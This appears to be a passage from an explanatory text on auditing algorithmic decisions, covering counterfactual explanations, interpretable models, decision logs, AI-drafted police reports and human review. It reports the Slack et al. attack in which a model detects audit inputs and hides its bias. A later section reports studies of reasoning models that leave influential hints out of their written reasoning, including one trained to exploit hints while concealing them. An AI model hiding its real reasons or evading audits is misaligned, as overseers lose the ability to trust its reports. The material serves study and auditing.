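A counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed finding one by searching for an altered record x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

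λ × ( f(x′) − target )² + distance(x, x′)

The left-hand term penalizes a record whose output f(x′) misses the target, and the right-hand term penalizes one that differs greatly from the real record x. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. To measure the distance between the two records, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by how much that input typically varies, then add up the results. This measure favors changes to only a few inputs, which are easier to understand.

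Counterfactual explanations have been tested on a model that scores diabetes risk from 0 to 1. The explanation for one woman was that her score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after a glucose drink had been 154.3. This describes the model and is not medical advice, because the method changes each input without considering what else in the body would change with it.

The choice of distance measure can determine the explanation. Wachter and colleagues also used a model that predicted law students' grades from their race, entrance exam score and earlier grade average. When the distance measure ignored the different scales of the inputs, the search produced a grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. After they adjusted for scale, the search changed the exam scores instead. For both Black students in their sample, it also changed race to white, which revealed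 that the model was biased. None of the white students' explanations mentioned race, although the same model scored them, so a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race didn't affect the prediction.

Most cases have several valid counterfactuals. The shoplifter's Public Safety Assessment scores added up to 9, which put him in Arizona's strictest category, and any one of four changes would have taken him out of it.

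| Change | Failure-to-appear score | New-arrest score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| No pending charge | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| No missed court date | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Aged 23 instead of 21 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| No prior conviction | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A court that wanted to appear reasonable could tell the defendant about the missed court date, which was his own fault, and leave out his age. He could discover the omission because the points are public. With a secret model, he would have only the explanation the court chose to give him.

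### Making a discriminatory model look harmless

An organization can also design a model to deceive the explanation method. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the unrealistic made-up records on which both methods test a model. Random changes might produce a 19-year-old with 30 prior convictions, for example. A program can learn to recognize such records, so the organization can combine two models:

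output = biased model, if the record looks real; harmless model, if it looks made up

Real defendants get the biased decision, but LIME and SHAP mostly measure the harmless model. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025), a study of manipulated fairness audits, mentions the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and ran cleanly only during them.

Slack and colleagues used records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, about half of them African American. Their biased model predicted reoffending for every African American defendant and nobody else. The harmless model used one invented input unrelated to race. They trained a standard classifier to recognize made-up records, using a mixture of real records and altered copies.

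Before the attack, LIME ranked race as the most important input. Afterward, the invented input ranked first for every defendant in the test set. In one example, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to zero. The attack on SHAP removed race from first place for 84 percent of defendants, or 67 percent when the harmless model used two invented inputs. The combined model built to fool LIME still made the same decisions as the biased model for 100 percent of defendants, and the one built to fool SHAP did so for 91 percent.

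The attack works only if the classifier can tell real records from made-up ones reasonably well, and a model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. It hides the bias only from someone who relies on explanations. Anyone who counted the decisions by race would notice that the model labeled every African American defendant high-risk. Wachter and colleagues had already argued that large-scale statistics are generally better than explanations of individual decisions for finding systematic bias, and this case supports that view.

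An organization can manipulate explanations without changing its decision model. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes "fairwashing," in which an organization keeps its unfair model and publishes a surrogate that gives nearly the same outputs but looks fair. According to the survey, later work proved that this is possible even when the model's predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on explanations and does not inspect the model itself.

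An organization can also choose the most flattering of several honest explanations. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give the example of a lender rejecting a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Of five valid counterfactuals, the one with the fewest changes is to earn €28,000 and be a man. To avoid mentioning gender, the lender says afterwards that it measures closeness by a standard geometric distance. The best counterfactual is then, by a narrow margin (1.025 to 1.044), to earn €26,000, have a permanent job and be a year older.

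### Checking explanations from outside

Auditors have great difficulty catching this kind of selection. Hinns and colleagues found that innocent choices, such as the search method, often change counterfactuals more than cherry-picking does. Even an auditor with full access to the procedure may be unable to tell the difference. The researchers recommend standard, reproducible procedures, which would stop the lender from choosing its measure of distance after seeing the results.

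Auditors who see only decisions and explanations may have no comparable cases to check an explanation against. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, treat an explanation as a simple rule together with the region of cases where the rule is supposed to match the model. To check Anna's explanation, an auditor has to compare the model's decisions for other patients in her region with what her rule predicts. If the region contains no other patients, the auditor can't tell whether the hospital made the explanation up.

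With many inputs, the regions are usually almost empty. Suppose a region covers half of all patients on each input, and the inputs are independent. With 10 inputs, about one patient in 1,000 falls inside it, which is manageable for a large hospital. With 30 inputs, it is about one in a billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows as the regions shrink, and they conclude that patients or campaign groups who pool their explanations cannot verify those explanations in typical modern systems. An auditor would need access to the model itself. The proof covers LIME and anchors but not SHAP, which does not define a region.

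### The case for models people can read

If outsiders need the model to check an explanation, a model they can read would help. Rudin argues that institutions making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. An explanation that matched a complex model everywhere could replace it. An explanation that matches only 90 percent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which one. Anchors partly avoid this objection because they come with a stated scope and error rate, but they give no explanation to people the rule doesn't cover.

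Rudin also denies that simpler models are usually less accurate when the data are a table of meaningful facts. Any finite data set allows many models that are about equally accurate but differ in form. If this collection is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This argument is a reason to look for one, but the search may fail and can require a lot of resources.

A readable model also helps a judge combine the score with other information. COMPAS does not factor in the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. They may assume that the score already reflects the brutality of an assault, when they should weigh that separately. If the model had a short list of inputs, judges could see that seriousness is not one of them.

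Companies have little reason to offer models simple enough to read, since they cannot easily charge for a formula that fits on an index card. Rudin therefore suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model exists that is equally accurate. A weaker version of this rule would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how well interpretable ones perform on the same task.

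### Short rules for predicting reoffending

Criminal justice provides Rudin's best evidence. A program called CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimizes:

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, each extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. On the Broward County data, CORELS took less than a minute to find this model:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest within two years.
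- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses 137 items. COMPAS is a modest benchmark, because experts designed it by hand and it was never a state-of-the-art machine learning model. But Rudin also cites studies that found little difference between interpretable and standard machine learning methods across many definitions of reoffending and types of crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise say the evidence that machine learning beats older methods in this field is mixed.

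None of these tools predicts very well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools whose AUC values ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to reoffend or miss court than to a randomly chosen person who does not, so random guessing would score 0.5. Courts would probably lose little accuracy by switching to short rules, mainly because the current tools are not very accurate.

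Equally accurate models can give different predictions for the same person. If the shoplifter's one misdemeanor is his only prior offense, the CORELS rules predict no arrest, while the Public Safety Assessment gives him 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest. The two tools cover different periods and define their inputs differently, so both may be right. A court choosing among readable models that perform about equally well should still be able to explain its choice.

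### Scans and free text

In medicine, the case for readable models is strong when the data are tabular. Doctors already use hundreds of point scores, and software can now find good ones automatically. Rudin describes a collaborator who spent months trying to build a score by hand before an optimization program helped him.

Images are harder, because a rule about individual pixels would mean nothing to a radiologist. Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new image with typical parts of training images. To identify a sparrow, it might match the head and throat to those of known sparrows, then add up the similarities. These matches are part of the calculation rather than a post-hoc explanation. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. However, her example uses birds rather than tumors. The network also learns its own measure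 of similarity, so a radiologist could see which patches it had matched without knowing why they were scored as similar.

Rudin's own example of a medical failure shows that post-hoc explanations have some use here. A network that read chest X-rays had learned to rely on the word "portable," which was printed on some images to indicate the type of machine. She writes that either an interpretable model or an explanation of the opaque network would have revealed this.

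Free text is the hardest case for readable models. Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) judged that almost no rule-based system suits text or images. Leonelli argues that Rudin wrote when institutions could still choose between a readable model and an opaque one, whereas today "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." An LLM, or large language model, is the type of system behind modern chatbots. Leonelli proposes that the LLM should only extract facts from a document, such as a person's income and employment status. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by stated probabilities, would then do the reasoning in a form people can inspect. This would make the reasoning readable but not the extraction, which Leonelli acknowledges is an unsolved problem. If the LLM misread a doctor's note, the network's reasoning would be readable but based on a false fact.

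### What a readable model leaves open

Wrong inputs are a problem for readable models too. Under the CORELS rules, if a clerk mistakenly enters a fourth prior offense for a 30-year-old who has three, the prediction changes to arrest. Someone has to compare the entry with the court record to find the mistake.

The model may also predict the wrong thing. CORELS predicts arrest, which depends on where police patrol and whom they stop as well as on who commits crimes. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the most accurate rules for predicting arrest will reproduce that difference, and a reader could not detect it from the four lines above.

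Someone also has to decide how much risk justifies detention. Rudin reproduces a readable score for arrest within three years of release, in which 0 points means a risk of 26.9 percent and 1 point means 50 percent. A parole board could set its threshold at either level. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this choice is moral, because a board with a lower threshold detains more people who would not have reoffended, while one with a higher threshold releases more people who will.

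## Decision logs and the reasons language models write

Someone who doubts a past decision needs to know what happened, even if no one can explain the model. A decision log records this. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra describe the ideal as an auditable chain from the source data through the decision and action to the eventual effect.

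### One missed deterioration

In an invented case, a 68-year-old woman is recovering from surgery. A sepsis model scores each patient on her ward every 15 minutes and sends an alert when the score reaches 30. She deteriorates overnight, and treatment for septic shock begins only at 07:35. The table shows the decision log's entries for two of her scores. A real log would include every input, not only lactate.

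| What the log records | Score at 03:30 | Score at 05:15 |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate as received | 1.2 (normal) | 4.1 (high) |
| Source of the value | Hospital laboratory, sample taken 22:10 | Hospital laboratory, sample taken 02:40, result released 03:20, received 05:05 |
| Model version | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Output and threshold | 24, threshold 30 | 41, threshold 30 |
| What the reviewer saw, and for how long | Nothing, as there was no alert | Alert sent to a nurse who had moved to another ward; a doctor opened it at 06:20 for 8 seconds |
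| Action taken | None | Alert dismissed |
| Reason for override | – | Left blank |
| Later outcome | Septic shock, treated from 07:35 | Septic shock, treated from 07:35 |

By 03:30 the laboratory had released the high lactate result, but a faulty connection between two computer systems delayed it, so the model used a normal value from the evening before. Because the log holds the other inputs and the model version, the hospital can rerun the 03:30 score with the right lactate. If the new score is 38, the fault delayed the alert by an hour and 45 minutes.

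The alert then went unopened for 65 minutes. After the doctor dismissed it, another 75 minutes passed before a colleague started treatment.

A SHAP attribution might have shown lactate lowering the score at 03:30, but not that the value was more than five hours old. It could not have shown the unopened alert or the dismissal, because both came after the model produced its output.

The hospital can also tell from the log whom to ask. Its technicians can repair the connection, and the ward can change who receives alerts. The hospital still doesn't know whether the doctor was careless, since she might have examined the patient minutes earlier and found nothing alarming. If the software had required a reason, she could have recorded that.

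A hospital that logs only alerts would have no entry for 03:30, so its investigators would start at 05:15 and miss the longest of the three delays.

### Patterns across many cases

A hospital with thousands of log entries can calculate how often its staff override the model, but that rate alone doesn't show whether they were right to do so. If 13 to 26 percent of sepsis warnings are correct, as Wong and colleagues found, doctors who dismissed every false alarm and acted on every correct one would override 74 to 87 percent of them. An override rate of 80 percent could therefore reflect excellent or poor judgment, and the hospital needs the later outcomes to tell which. Outcomes can also mislead, because the log may count an alert as false when a nurse responded early enough to prevent sepsis.

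Review times put an upper limit on how much someone read. At about four words a second, a doctor who dismisses a 300-word page after 8 seconds can have read only about 30 words of it. A long review time doesn't show that she read the whole page, because it may have stayed open while she answered the phone.

Logs can also reveal drift, a gradual or sudden change in how a model behaves. Suppose the share of patients above the threshold rises from 6 to 9 percent in the week a hospital installs an update. To find out whether the patients or the model changed, the hospital can run last month's stored inputs through both versions. If the old version flags 6 percent of those patients and the new one flags 9 percent, the update caused the rise.

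A log cannot explain why the model turned certain inputs into a certain score, however many entries it has. It also cannot prove that a reviewer thought about a case. When a doctor records a dismissal after 90 seconds with the reason "clinical judgment", the doctor may have examined the case carefully or may always pick that phrase from the menu.

### Keeping a log honest and private

The institution that made a mistake usually holds the log, so it has a motive and an opportunity to alter the log. One protection is to give each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. If someone later changes a recorded time from 8 seconds to 80, the codes from that entry onward no longer match. The institution could still recalculate all of them, so it should regularly deposit the latest code with an outsider, such as a regulator. Hashes don't help if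 an entry was false from the start or was never made.

The log also has to last as long as people can complain or sue. If a hospital deletes its logs after six months, a patient whose lawyer requests them in the second year gets nothing. But a log kept for years is another copy of the medical record that thieves could steal, and it also contains details of how each employee works. Access should therefore depend on the job. A safety team may need whole entries, while a vendor fixing a fault can usually work without names. The patient needs her own entries, including the dismissal. The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, but this does little for a patient who cannot obtain the log. Managers should be careful with review times, because if they discipline people for short ones, staff will learn to leave the page open.

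### Who wrote the police report?

Police reports influence whom prosecutors charge and whom courts detain, and AI now drafts some of them. The best-known product is Draft One from Axon, the largest American supplier of police body cameras. Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft report. The officer edits the draft and signs a statement that it is accurate. In Michigan, a "small but growing number" of departments use AI for reports, according to ABC 10 News' *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026).

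AI-drafted police reports contain errors. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) describes how *The Princess and the Frog*, playing in the background, led a draft in Heber City, Utah, to state that an officer had turned into a frog. Any reader would catch that error, but it is more dangerous when a draft presents a suspect's "yeah" as agreement, since he may have meant only that he was listening.

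Evidence on the benefits is mixed. Police departments told the California radio station KVPR (2025) that the software saves significant time and that some of its reports are better than those officers write alone. But *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a study of AI for analyzing police footage, cites a randomized trial in which a drafting tool did not change how long reports took. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a double-blind comparison of 113 pairs of reports, using another drafting system. Experts rated the AI-assisted reports higher on terminology (4.20 against 3.97), but that rating does not measure whether a report is true, which can be checked only by comparing it with the footage.

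In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported that Draft One did not keep its drafts. Once an officer had copied the text into a report and closed the window, nobody could tell which words the AI had written. An Axon product manager said the company designed it this way to avoid creating "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. Another Axon employee compared the software to a word processor, saying that no one expects officers to save every draft they type.

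The comparison is weak because an officer's own drafts come from someone who was at the scene, while Draft One generates its drafts from a recording. EFF also points out that an officer whose testimony contradicts his report could blame the AI, and that this would be hard to disprove without the AI's draft.

Departments also had trouble identifying which reports they had used Draft One to write. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida was able to find more than 3,000 from about four months because its reports carried a searchable disclosure.

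### California's rule and its gaps

California's Senate Bill 524 took effect on January 1, 2026, as Felix, Kanewske and Elliott (2026), in *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape*, note in a guide for police leaders. The text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, an archived copy of the law, requires every police agency to have a policy under which:

- a report written wholly or partly with AI names the program and discloses its use;
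- the officer who prepared it signs to confirm that the facts are true.

The agency must also keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it processed. The draft does not count as the officer's statement, so he is not bound by words he removed. San Diego Police Department (2025) told its staff that the policy is required even for a department with no AI programs.

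An earlier version of the bill, published by the California Legislature (2025), would have required the program to keep every change to the draft and record who made it. The enacted law omits this requirement. A defense lawyer can still compare the first draft with the signed report to see what changed overall, but not when or in what order.

Axon has since made it possible to comply with California's rule. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes an option to keep original drafts, which was announced for December 2025. The option is off by default, so a California agency has to turn it on. A second setting automatically deletes drafts when the agency deletes the footage they are based on. If the agency keeps reports longer than footage, using that setting would break California's rule, and the guide advises such agencies to leave it off. Supervisors can now also get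 a single report of Draft One use by all their officers.

Some information in Axon's audit trail can help supervisors catch misconduct. By default, Draft One blocks reports about felonies and arrests. The audit trail records the incident type an officer enters, so a supervisor can see whether the officer was blocked and then entered a lesser charge to get around the restriction.

However, the trail omits the notes that an officer can type or dictate for the AI to include before it generates a draft. Axon stores only the fact that the officer supplied some. If a claim that the suspect reached for his waistband appears in the first draft, a lawyer who has that draft might still not be able to tell whether the AI misread the transcript or the officer added the claim himself.

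Axon's tests of whether officers read their drafts are also easy to pass without much thought. An agency can have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, which the officer must delete before submitting the report. Deleting them shows that he looked at the text, but he can do it without comparing the draft with the video. The agency can also require him to change a minimum share of the words, set between 10 and 40 percent. Moving words counts as changing them, so he could meet a 10 percent requirement on a 400-word draft by moving a 40-word paragraph.

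When a police report discloses AI help but the court doesn't have the AI's draft, the court may be unable to judge the report's allegations. In October 2026 an Arizona trooper arrested a man for drunk driving after allegedly clocking him at over 100 miles an hour. Henderson (2026) reports in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* that the trooper's statement disclosed help from another tool, Truleo AI, and added that all the facts came from the officer. The court commissioner wrote that he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations. He found no probable cause and released the man, who then missed his court date. That November, Grigg (2026) reported in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* that the county's prosecutors had emailed police agencies about such disclosures.

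California's law might not have helped the commissioner, because it requires police to keep the first draft but not to attach it to the report. According to EFF, Utah requires a disclosure and a certification that the officer checked the report. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refuse AI-assisted narratives.

Stored drafts could also help detect bias that no single report would reveal. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, warns that a company selling both report software and other police equipment has an interest in how reports describe that equipment. Axon, for example, sells both report software and Tasers. Stanley describes an incentive, not proven misconduct. An auditor with several hundred drafts and the matching footage could check whether the drafts tend to leave out Taser malfunctions.

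### Do language models give their real reasons?

Even a complete record of what a language model wrote does not establish why the model wrote it. Many models now write out reasoning before they answer, and any of them will give reasons on request. A hospital could store this text in its log next to the doctor's reasons. But the model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, as a plausible continuation of what came before, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

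Researchers test whether a model's explanation reflects what influenced its answer by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a detailed rationale may still omit something that influenced the answer.

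The same researchers then trained a model by rewarding it for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to choose them more than 99 percent of the time, but in most of the settings they tested, it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

Matton, Ness and colleagues ran a medical version in *Walk the Talk?*, also from 2025. They took exam questions about patients and used a second language model to alter one fact at a time, such as a symptom. They then compared how much each fact affected the answer with how often the explanation gave it as a reason. In some cases the explanations were misleading about which clinical evidence had influenced the answer, which could lead a doctor to check the wrong part of the chart.

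The problem seems rarer in the better models when no hints are planted. In the 2025 study *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether place A is farther south than place B and whether B is farther south than A. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The researchers found such rationalization in 13 percent of pairs for GPT-4o mini but in only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. This is compatible with the earlier Claude result, because a model can be consistent on ordinary questions and still fail to mention a hint that influenced its answer.

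*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. A model can follow a professor's hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to do a long dose calculation without writing out the steps. If so, the steps are part of the computation, and a pharmacist who finds an error in them has probably found the cause of a wrong dose. Judging which patient seems sicker is more like following the hint, because the model may not need written steps to do it. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in all these tests, so the percentages may not apply to what a hospital buys today, but a hospital can repeat the tests on its own model.

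A logged rationale is good evidence of what the reviewer was shown. It can also expose mistakes, such as citing a normal lactate when the chart has a high one. A rationale that gives an improper factor as a reason is strong grounds for investigation, but the absence of such a factor is much weaker evidence that it had no influence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a note about past drug use influenced a recommendation against intensive care. If the model's rationales disclose such influences a quarter of the time and never report false ones, a rationale that omits the note lowers the probability only to 43 percent.

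She would learn more by rerunning the case with and without the note. If the model recommends against intensive care in 70 of 100 runs with the note and 40 of 100 without it, the note affects the recommendation, even if no rationale mentions it. To rerun the case, she needs the full text that the model received, its settings and the same version of the model. Vendors retire old versions, so a hospital that wants to be able to rerun cases has to secure continued access in the contract.

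## How a human check adds and removes errors

A decision log can show that a reviewer looked at an AI output and what she did next. Whether reviews like hers improve decisions is a separate question, because someone who can correct a wrong output can also overrule a right one. The answer depends on three numbers:

- e is the AI's error rate.
- s is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects.
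- f is the share of its correct outputs that she spoils.

After review, the error rate is:

e(1 − s) + f(1 − e)

The first term covers the errors she leaves in place, and the second covers the errors she adds. Review therefore reduces errors only if:

s / f > (1 − e) / e

If the AI is wrong in 10 percent of cases, the right-hand side is 9. The reviewer must then be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong output as to make a right one wrong. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 cases.

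| AI error rate (e) | s | f | Errors before review | Errors left in place | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 5% | 100 | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| 10% | 55% | 5% | 100 | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| 5% | 55% | 5% | 50 | 22.5 | 47.5 | 70 |

In the first row, the reviewer corrects 40 errors and adds 45, so accepting every output would have left fewer errors. In the second row, she corrects 55, and her review reduces the total. In the third row, the vendor has halved the AI's error rate and the reviewer works as she did in the second row. Her review now raises the total from 50 errors to 70, because there are fewer errors for her to find and more correct outputs for her to wrongly change.

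s may also fall as the AI improves. The remaining errors are likely to be subtle, and people pay less attention when they rarely find anything wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in a 1983 paper on automation that institutions install a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the same operator to check it. Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that judging a prediction is harder than making one.

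Even a good reviewer can do harm if she does not know when to trust her own judgment over the AI's. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and a doctor who reviews them is right 85 percent of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the AI's. If she always follows her own judgment, she corrects 85 of the AI's errors but also reverses 135 of its 900 correct outputs, so the total rises to 150 errors. To improve on the AI, she has to override it selectively, ideally when she has information it lacks, such as how the patient looks.

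### What an explanation can change

An explanation could help by raising s or lowering f. If a chart shows that a normal lactate value lowered the risk score, a doctor who has just seen a high result might notice the mistake. Another doctor, about to dismiss a correct alert, might see from the chart that she had overlooked a fall in blood pressure. If the doctors ignore the chart, neither number changes.

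An explanation can also simply make the AI more persuasive, which lowers both s and f. If s drops from 40 to 20 percent and f from 5 to 2 percent, with an AI error rate of 10 percent, the total falls from 105 errors to 98, even though the reviewer catches half as many of the AI's mistakes. Removing the reviewer would bring the total to 100, which is most of the same gain. If an experiment reports only overall accuracy, readers could therefore mistake deference for understanding. Green cites research in which people trusted recommendations more when they came with explanations unrelated to how the algorithm worked.

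### Errors that do different amounts of harm

The formula gives all errors equal weight, but they seldom do equal harm. Suppose a sepsis model makes 100 errors, of which 20 are missed cases and 80 are false alarms. A reviewer corrects 12 of the missed cases and 28 of the false alarms, but adds 45 new false alarms. The total rises to 105 errors, but only 8 are missed cases. If a missed case does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the total harm falls from 280 units to 177.

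Courts have no agreed way to weigh one kind of error against another, because doing so is a moral choice, like setting a risk threshold for detention. They also never learn whether a detained defendant would have returned for trial, so they couldn't count all their errors even if they agreed on how to weigh them.

### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

An institution can sometimes reduce errors by giving the same reviewer fewer cases. Suppose the AI marks 200 of the 1,000 cases as uncertain, and these contain 60 of its 100 errors. A reviewer who corrects 40 percent of the AI's errors (s) and wrongly changes 5 percent of its correct decisions (f) would fix 24 of the 60 errors and add 7, leaving 43. With the 40 errors in the cases she doesn't see, the total is 83, compared with 105 when she reviews everything.

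This works only if the AI can identify its doubtful outputs. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, warns against assuming that it can. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that a system may not hand over to a person even when it detects high uncertainty. Selective review also leaves 40 people with wrong outputs that nobody checks, so they depend on being able to complain afterward.

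### What a reviewer needs

The EDPS adopts four conditions from earlier research: a means of intervening, access to relevant information, freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. It adds that reviewers need enough time and expertise. A year later, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached similar conclusions in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's statement that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough." The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the output. Crick, a British government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

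To catch errors, a reviewer first needs the relevant information. In the invented sepsis case, anyone who looked up the 03:30 score would have needed to see that the lactate value behind it was over five hours old. Without such information, staff overrides will have little to do with whether the output was right. A hospital can test whether its screen shows enough by planting out-of-date values in copies of past cases and giving them to two groups of doctors, one using the normal screen and the other the full chart. If only the second group finds the errors, the hospital should change the screen.

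Reviewers need to know what an output means as well as knowing medicine or law. The EDPS describes a scale for predicting serious partner violence in the Basque Country, where judges and police reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its results. Asking staff what a score means is a quick test. A nurse who reads an Epic sepsis score as a percentage needs more training. The EDPS recommends including examples of system failures in training, because research suggests that seeing them reduces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. According to Green, training reduces this bias but does not eliminate it.

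Lack of time is easier to detect. An official who has to review 200 cases in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. Her employer could test how much this matters by giving her two similar sets of cases with planted errors, one at the usual pace and one with no time limit. If she catches many more errors with no time limit, more training will not solve the problem.

Independence is harder to judge from ordinary records. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. That might mean the officers deferred to the system, or that it was usually right. An auditor can distinguish between these explanations with a blind second read, in which another officer assesses the same case without seeing the recommendation, and the auditor compares the results. If officers who cannot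 see the recommendation disagree with it in 20 percent of cases, and those who can see it disagree in only 5 percent, it is heavily influencing the officers who see it. The auditor still needs to find out who was right, because that influence may improve their decisions.

A related safeguard is to make the reviewer record her own judgment before seeing the AI's output. Green reports that this can improve decisions made with algorithms. It takes extra time, so it suits routine scans better than emergencies. A doctor who has committed to an answer may also be reluctant to change it when the AI is right.

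Finally, a reviewer needs the authority to override the output in practice as well as on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated demands to repay welfare, staff could override the system but had targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore treat authority as real only if overriding the system does not harm the reviewer's career.

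An auditor can trace overrides to see how many managers reversed, and check whether the people who made the overrides received worse appraisals. The auditor can also plant errors that favor the institution to see whether reviewers catch them. The EDPS cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. An insurer whose reviewers correct wrongly approved claims but miss wrongly denied ones may have the same problem.

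### Measuring s and f

Airports already test baggage screeners with planted errors. A system called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted each one. This keeps screeners alert and measures their performance.

Hospitals would have to be more careful, because a planted alert could draw a nurse away from a sick patient and a falsely reassuring score could delay treatment. Using past or simulated cases is safer, although staff who know they are being tested may try harder than usual.

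Planted errors also measure only s, the share of AI errors that reviewers correct. To measure f, the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change, an institution has to include correct outputs in the test. When the AI is right 90 percent of the time, each percentage point of f adds nine errors per 1,000 cases, while each percentage point of s removes one. Reviewers who have learned to expect planted errors may become suspicious of everything and do worse on real cases.

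Small tests give imprecise estimates of s and f. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the true value of s could plausibly be from 28 to 54 percent. If they spoil 10 of 200 correct outputs, f could be between about 3 and 9 percent, or roughly 25 to 80 added errors per 1,000 cases. With these results, the hospital would not know whether review helps. It should add many more correct cases to the test before spending money on more planted errors.

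Adding a second reviewer does not necessarily help either. Suppose two reviewers work independently, each with an s of 40 percent and an f of 5 percent. If either can override the AI alone, they catch 64 percent of its errors but wrongly override nearly 10 percent of its correct outputs, leaving about 124 errors in total. If they must agree before overriding, they catch only 16 percent of its errors but wrongly override almost no correct outputs, and the total falls to about 86. Real reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, so these figures are only a guide. The EDPS distinguishes between reviewers who work in parallel, without seeing each other's decisions, and a second reviewer who checks the first one's decision. The second arrangement encourages reflection, but the first reviewer's view can influence the second.

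Regulators have begun to ask for evidence of this kind. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects organizations to document how they sample cases and how much error they will tolerate, log overrides with reasons, and report test results to senior management. But the EDPS says there are still no standard measures of oversight. Johann Laux, who studies the subject at Oxford, told the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast in 2026 that an organization can nominally meet an oversight requirement by giving its reviewer two sheets of instructions. To learn whether the instructions work, it would have to test the reviewer afterward, which is slow and expensive.

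### Green's objection

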